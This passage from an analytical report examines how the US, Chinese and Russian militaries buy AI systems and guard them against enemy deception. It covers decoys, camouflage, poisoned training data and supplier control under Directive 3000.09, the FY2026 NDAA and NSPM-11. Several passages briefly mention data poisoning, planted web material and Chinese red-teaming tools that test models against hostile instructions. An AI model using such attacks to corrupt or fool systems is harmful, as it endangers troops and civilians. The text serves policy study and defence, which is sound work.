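The original, unarmed version of the drone network is largely exempt from these rules because the directive excludes unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapons. The ranking software at the command post might count as part of a semi-autonomous weapon because it points out targets to an operator. It would then need testing but no senior review, since the commander chooses each target. An enemy who deceives the software could still make the army shell an empty field.

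CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should include software that selects targets and directs other weapons. That would close part of the gap. But their definition still requires the software to act without further human intervention, so it might not cover a program that only advises.

It is unknown how often the reviews have stopped or changed a weapon. The Pentagon has said little about how it applies the process to particular weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). There is no known public case of officials rejecting an AI weapon because an enemy could fool it.

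### What Congress requires

Congress has gone further on cybersecurity. The defence authorization act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, contains two sections on the security of military AI. Unlike a directive, they bind the defence secretary until Congress changes them.

Section 1512 of the US National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026 (FY2026 NDAA) requires a department-wide policy on the cybersecurity of AI at the Pentagon. AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists a report on threats and protective measures due by 31 August 2026 in its entry *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512*, although that date comes from a machine-generated summary. Section 1513 requires a security framework for the AI that the Pentagon buys. The department must weigh the cost of each security requirement against its benefit and work with companies and universities, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA,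 Section 1513* (2025).

Section 1513 is probably the more important one for suppliers. Ferraro, in *CMMC for AI*, calls it "an important first" and notes that it covers physical security as well as cybersecurity. CMMC is the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, the Pentagon's existing scheme for checking how contractors protect information. A comparable scheme for AI could require a supplier to show who has access to a model's weights. The requirements will affect suppliers once they appear in their contracts. It is unclear how far the Pentagon has carried out either section.

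These laws protect best against theft and tampering. An enemy can paint zebra stripes on a truck or set out a decoy without breaching a network or breaking a rule on access to data. A supplier could therefore meet every cybersecurity requirement and still deliver a model that mistakes a plywood decoy for a howitzer.

Buyers could also demand a list of a model's components, often called an AI bill of materials. It might name the public model the supplier started with, the data sets used to adapt it and the software that runs it. If investigators later found poisoned pictures in one data set, the army could search its lists and find every affected system in minutes. But a supplier who adapts someone else's model may not know what data that model was trained on. An enemy who stole the list would also learn which public model to practise attacks on.

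Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to use data sources that the relevant staff can inspect and audit, but a supplier could meet that standard without such a list. Concern about data extends beyond weapons. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, cites models trained on flawed data as one of the concerns behind its review of federal AI purchases.

Congress's proposals for fiscal 2027 include measures for both caution and speed. A House Armed Services subcommittee draft contains a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities and a framework for deploying AI models rapidly. A Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). These committee texts are not binding unless they are enacted.

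### Control over the supplier

Trump ordered the update to the directive in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which binds the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. The memorandum requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines robustness as maintaining performance under varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". That standard is hard to meet for a model trained only on conditions its engineers could photograph.

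The memorandum treats suppliers, as well as enemies, as possible sources of interference. Agencies must ensure that neither a company nor an adversary can block, disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Requiring approval protects against harmful remote updates, but it also delays updates that could repair a weakness overnight.

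This clause followed a dispute with Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. On 27 February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then directed the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk and bar defence contractors from working with it, as the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) recounts. The dispute concerned autonomous weapons, and there is no public evidence that an enemy had tampered with Claude, although the term "supply-chain risk" suggests sabotage.

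The memorandum provides only an indirect link to fear of losing control. It blames earlier administrations for "dangerous dependencies on single vendors" but never names Anthropic. The dispute was unresolved when the Congressional Research Service updated its account on 21 April 2026, and the designation's status may have changed since then.

The memorandum's remedy is to buy from several companies, which also adds the variety of models that helps against deception. But it directs agencies to share models for common missions, which reduces that benefit. CSIS reports that in March 2026 the deputy defense secretary made Maven a formal programme and effectively the central system in the Pentagon's effort to connect all its forces. This reduces the benefit further, because a military with several suppliers can still send all its reports through one piece of software.

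The law firm Crowell & Moring, which published Ferraro's article, expects the memorandum's principles to become contract requirements (*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, 2026). Agencies had 120 days, until 3 October, to draft baseline security practices and standard testing methods. The memorandum also calls for an AI test range, if Congress provides the money. A shared range would help programmes that can't afford hundreds of trials of their own. It could also store captured decoys and camouflage, so that each programme doesn't have to devise its own simulated enemy.

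### The pressure for speed

The same memorandum also required the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to change their buying procedures within those 120 days so that they could adopt the most advanced models quickly. Hegseth had already pushed for faster adoption in the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, which called for making new commercial models available within 30 days of their public release. According to the strategy, the risk of moving too slowly is greater than the risk of "imperfect alignment", which means that a model doesn't do quite what its users intend.

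Hegseth's approach does leave room for security. Lawfare notes that he defined "responsible AI" partly as AI that the department uses securely, and says the Pentagon and Congress appear to agree on cybersecurity. But it warns that the Pentagon might carry out its broader framework for assessing AI models with less attention to safety than the law suggests.

Speed and security conflict most in testing. The Pentagon's operational test office issued a manual on AI-enabled and autonomous systems in December 2024, and Directive 3000.09 makes the office responsible for setting realistic standards. In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office cut to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, roughly half its earlier size. The services conduct most of the trials themselves, so the cut does not halve the amount of testing, but it leaves fewer independent people to check whether the enemy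 a service assumes in its trials is too easy to beat.

The general rules for testing weapons also have gaps. According to *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025), GAO found in December 2025 that the Pentagon's engineering and testing policies did not describe specific processes for applying leading practices. The individual services' policies generally added little, so a programme can comply with all of these policies and still test badly.

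*The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes a later GAO report in which officials said their AI weapons and projects did not always follow the Pentagon's AI guidelines closely. The projects GAO surveyed included target recognition and "counter-camouflage". Counter-camouflage is a case of expected deception changing what the Pentagon buys, because it is meant to see through that deception. More than most projects, it needs to be tested against an enemy who keeps changing the camouflage.

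US senator Gallego (2026) worried that a quick rewrite of Directive 3000.09 would make this worse. A week after Trump's memorandum, he wrote to Hegseth to ask how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if the new version sped up fielding, compressed testing or limited human judgment over the use of force. Congress had addressed a related matter, waivers for autonomous weapons, in a provision of the 2026 act that LawAI counts among the most notable.

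The Pentagon has some good reasons to approve defensive weapons quickly, since a base under attack now gets no help from a weapon that arrives in three years. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo meant to shorten the historically long approval process for weapons that shoot down drones. Directive 3000.09 similarly exempts supervised weapons from senior review if they defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or mass attacks and engage only equipment, not people. However, human supervision is weakest during mass attacks.

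### What the PLA asks suppliers to build

The best public view of Chinese military buying comes from CSET's collection of more than 9,000 AI-related requests to suppliers that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. The requests show what units wanted, but not whether companies delivered it or whether it worked. The collection excludes classified purchases, and CSET found no requests for major weapons in it.

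Most of the requests CSET studied had small budgets and short schedules, often three to six months, which CSET reads as a sign of experiments and prototypes. Three months is probably too little time to build a system, collect examples of enemy deception and test the system against them. Such a short schedule may be reasonable for a prototype that will never leave the laboratory, but it becomes a problem if the prototype goes straight to a military unit after a successful demonstration.

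Some systems the PLA requested would give an enemy new ways to attack. The PLA wanted software to forecast unrest, political tension and other world events from news, social media and business data, using methods such as "deep web crawling and big data mining". Software that collects text this way is as exposed to planted material as the chatbots that cited the Pravda network. The PLA also requested a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles, and an opponent who corrupted it could affect all of those aircraft.

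Other requests show concern about reliability and deception. One was for communications with "low response latency, and high reliability" for a shared tactical network, and others were for tools to detect deepfakes. A deepfake detector protects against some false inputs, but it would not flag a real photograph of a plywood decoy gun. CSET did not count requests by technique or task, so its study cannot show whether the PLA's interest in protecting its AI is growing.

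The PLA aims its procurement requests especially at companies that have not worked with it before. This gives it access to better commercial AI than traditional defence firms can offer, but it also gives foreign intelligence services more laboratories and laptops where they might steal model weights or corrupt data. CSET found many of the requests strikingly explicit about sensitive capabilities, and an opponent could read them too. They are no longer online, which may be because someone chose to hide them or because they were routinely deleted.

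Chinese suppliers also depend on foreign technology. CSET found evidence that the PLA sought advanced American-designed chips and used Chinese language models that developers had trained on American processors. An army that feared hidden functions in foreign hardware would have reason to avoid both. Chinese officers may have that fear but accept the risk because Chinese chips are slower or scarce. Buying Chinese technology would still leave other risks, since a Chinese model can be trained on a poisoned web page as easily as an American one.

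Defense One describes rules for how PLA units collect, label and track data. These rules could help engineers trace a corrupted example to its source. But because they also affect units' performance scores, they might encourage commanders to submit tidy records of successful drills and leave out the confusing ones, which matter most for training a model to cope with deception.

### Chinese companies that sell deception and protection

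Chinese companies sell products for many of the methods in the *PLA Daily* scheme, from decoys to tools that test models. Defense One names companies in three lines of business.

Some companies sell equipment for physical deception. Huaqin Technology sells camouflage, and JX Gauss sells inflatable radar vehicles. Yangzhou Spark sells nets, suits, stealth coatings, smoke generators, radar reflectors and signature simulators, which imitate the heat or radar return of another object. An army could buy all of these products just to hide from human observers, without considering AI.

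Companies that specialise in electronic warfare sell equipment that produces false signals. Chengdu M&S Electronics lists false-target generators, radar decoy rounds, and simulators that replay hostile radar and radio signals. Balu Electronics makes communications-jamming simulators. Such simulators may be most useful for defence, because engineers can use them to test how their own receivers and software behave under attack.

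The software companies mostly present their products as protection. Tencent Cloud runs a team that attacks large models to find their flaws, and offers tools that block hostile instructions, tainted data and leaks. Qi'anxin's products simulate attacks and watch a model's inputs and outputs for tampering. RealAI's RealSafe automatically generates test cases meant to fool a model and measures how well it withstands them. Defense One points out that the same tools could help an attacker practise, though the attacker would still need a good copy of the target.

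None of this proves that the PLA has bought any of these products, since banks and hospitals also need to protect language models, and foreign armies might buy decoys. A signed contract, a delivery record or a photograph of the equipment with a Chinese unit would be evidence of a purchase. Even a product the PLA had bought might fail against a foreign model that its makers have never seen.

### Sovereignty and front-line demand in Russia

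Russian writers approach reliability partly through technological independence, one of the core assumptions that Puranen and Kukkola identified. An army that builds its own chips and models need not worry that a foreign supplier will cut it off or hide something in the hardware. But enemy camouflage can still fool home-made models, and may do so more easily if they are less accurate than foreign ones.

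Russia has not achieved this independence in its most advanced drones. CSIS judges that Russia, with its V2U, has come closer than any other country to fielding a fully autonomous drone. In June 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence agency reported that the V2U's computer used an American Nvidia processor on a Chinese-made board. Russian engineers apparently valued capability more than the greater safety of domestic parts.

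Russia has also changed how it chooses military software. According to CSIS, it effectively shelved a 20-year-old plan to connect all its forces in favour of tools that meet needs at the front. Civilian developers created one of these tools, Glaz/Groza, which Russian drone units now use. A newer system, Svod, is Russia's hurried response to Delta, the Ukrainian software that combines reports from drones, satellites and other sources on one map.

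Buying what front-line units ask for tests products in a way no test range can match, because a real enemy is trying to defeat them every day. Soldiers quickly find out that a drone loses its way under jamming, and they stop using it. They are much less likely to notice a stolen model or a slightly corrupted data set. This way of buying therefore favours protection against obvious attacks and may neglect hidden ones.

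Little is known about Russia's formal requirements for military AI beyond the defence ministry's 2022 concept. Directive 3000.09 requires trials against an enemy's countermeasures, and no public Russian text is known to do the same. CSIS describes Russia as free of the ethical and regulatory limits that apply in the West, but the absence of published rules is weak evidence for this because Russian approval procedures may be secret.

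### Does fear of attack lead to more reliable AI?

Fear of attack could make military AI more reliable. Commanders don't want weapons that an enemy can fool, so military buyers have a stronger reason to pay for reliable systems than most civilian buyers, whose systems may never face a determined opponent.

The American texts support this idea on paper, but the 2012 version of Directive 3000.09 already required weapons to work against adaptive adversaries, long before the current wave of military AI. Officials also demand reliability because they fear accidents and unlawful strikes, so it is hard to say how much of the demand comes from fear of enemy attack. Better evidence would be a programme that officials delayed, redesigned or cancelled because its AI failed against decoys or poisoned data, but none is publicly known in any of the three countries.

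At least some US military spending is going in a different direction. In late 2025 the Pentagon set up its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which is buying drones in large numbers, with $225 million. It requested about $54 billion for the group for fiscal 2027, 240 times as much, according to CSIS. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the planned command is supposed to be working by 1 October 2027. Its approved mission includes quickly building affordable unmanned systems and "winning the cost exchange", which means spending less than the enemy loses.

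An army that expects interference can have good reason to prefer cheap weapons to reliable ones. Suppose that, against an enemy who uses camouflage and jamming, a $6,000 drone hits its target 30% of the time and a hardened $60,000 drone hits 90% of the time. Each hit costs $20,000 with the cheap drone and about $67,000 with the hardened one, so a buyer who considers only cost per hit will choose the cheap drone.

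The cost per hit does not include the harm done by drones that hit the wrong target. To hit 30 trucks, the army must launch 100 cheap drones or about 33 hardened ones. If 5% of the cheap drones and 1% of the hardened ones hit a civilian vehicle instead, the army would hit an average of five civilian vehicles with the cheap drones and about 0.33 with the hardened ones. The cheap drones could also lose their cost advantage if they all run the same model, because a new paint scheme on the trucks that cut the hit rate from 30% to 3% would raise the cost of each hit to $200,000 until engineers updated the model.

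Expendable weapons therefore suit some jobs better than others. A decoy drone, or one that attacks radars far from any town, can fail often and harm only the side using it, but a drone that hunts trucks on a road shared with civilians would put them at risk if it failed as often. Directive 3000.09 ties the standard of testing to the possible consequences of an unintended attack, so an army that followed it would not accept weaker testing for the truck-hunting drone just because it was cheap.

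Fear of attack can also make militaries secretive about flaws. A service that finds a pattern its drones can't see has reason to tell very few people, since a leak would show the enemy which pattern to paint. But other units may use the same model and encounter the same pattern. The programme office also has a self-interested reason to keep quiet, because reporting a flaw could delay its schedule. The House proposal for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities could help if units in different services can read each other's reports on a secure network.

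Some analysts conclude that armies should field AI sooner. CSIS argues that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture", because Russia learns from every engagement in Ukraine while the United States deliberates. Early use reveals weaknesses that testers would never think of, but it also gives the enemy wrecks to study and time to prepare countermeasures. CSIS proposes gaining experience in American training areas first and evaluating the AI systematically. That could produce more reliable weapons than waiting or rushing, provided the units playing the enemy are really free to cheat, as the Marines with the cardboard box did.
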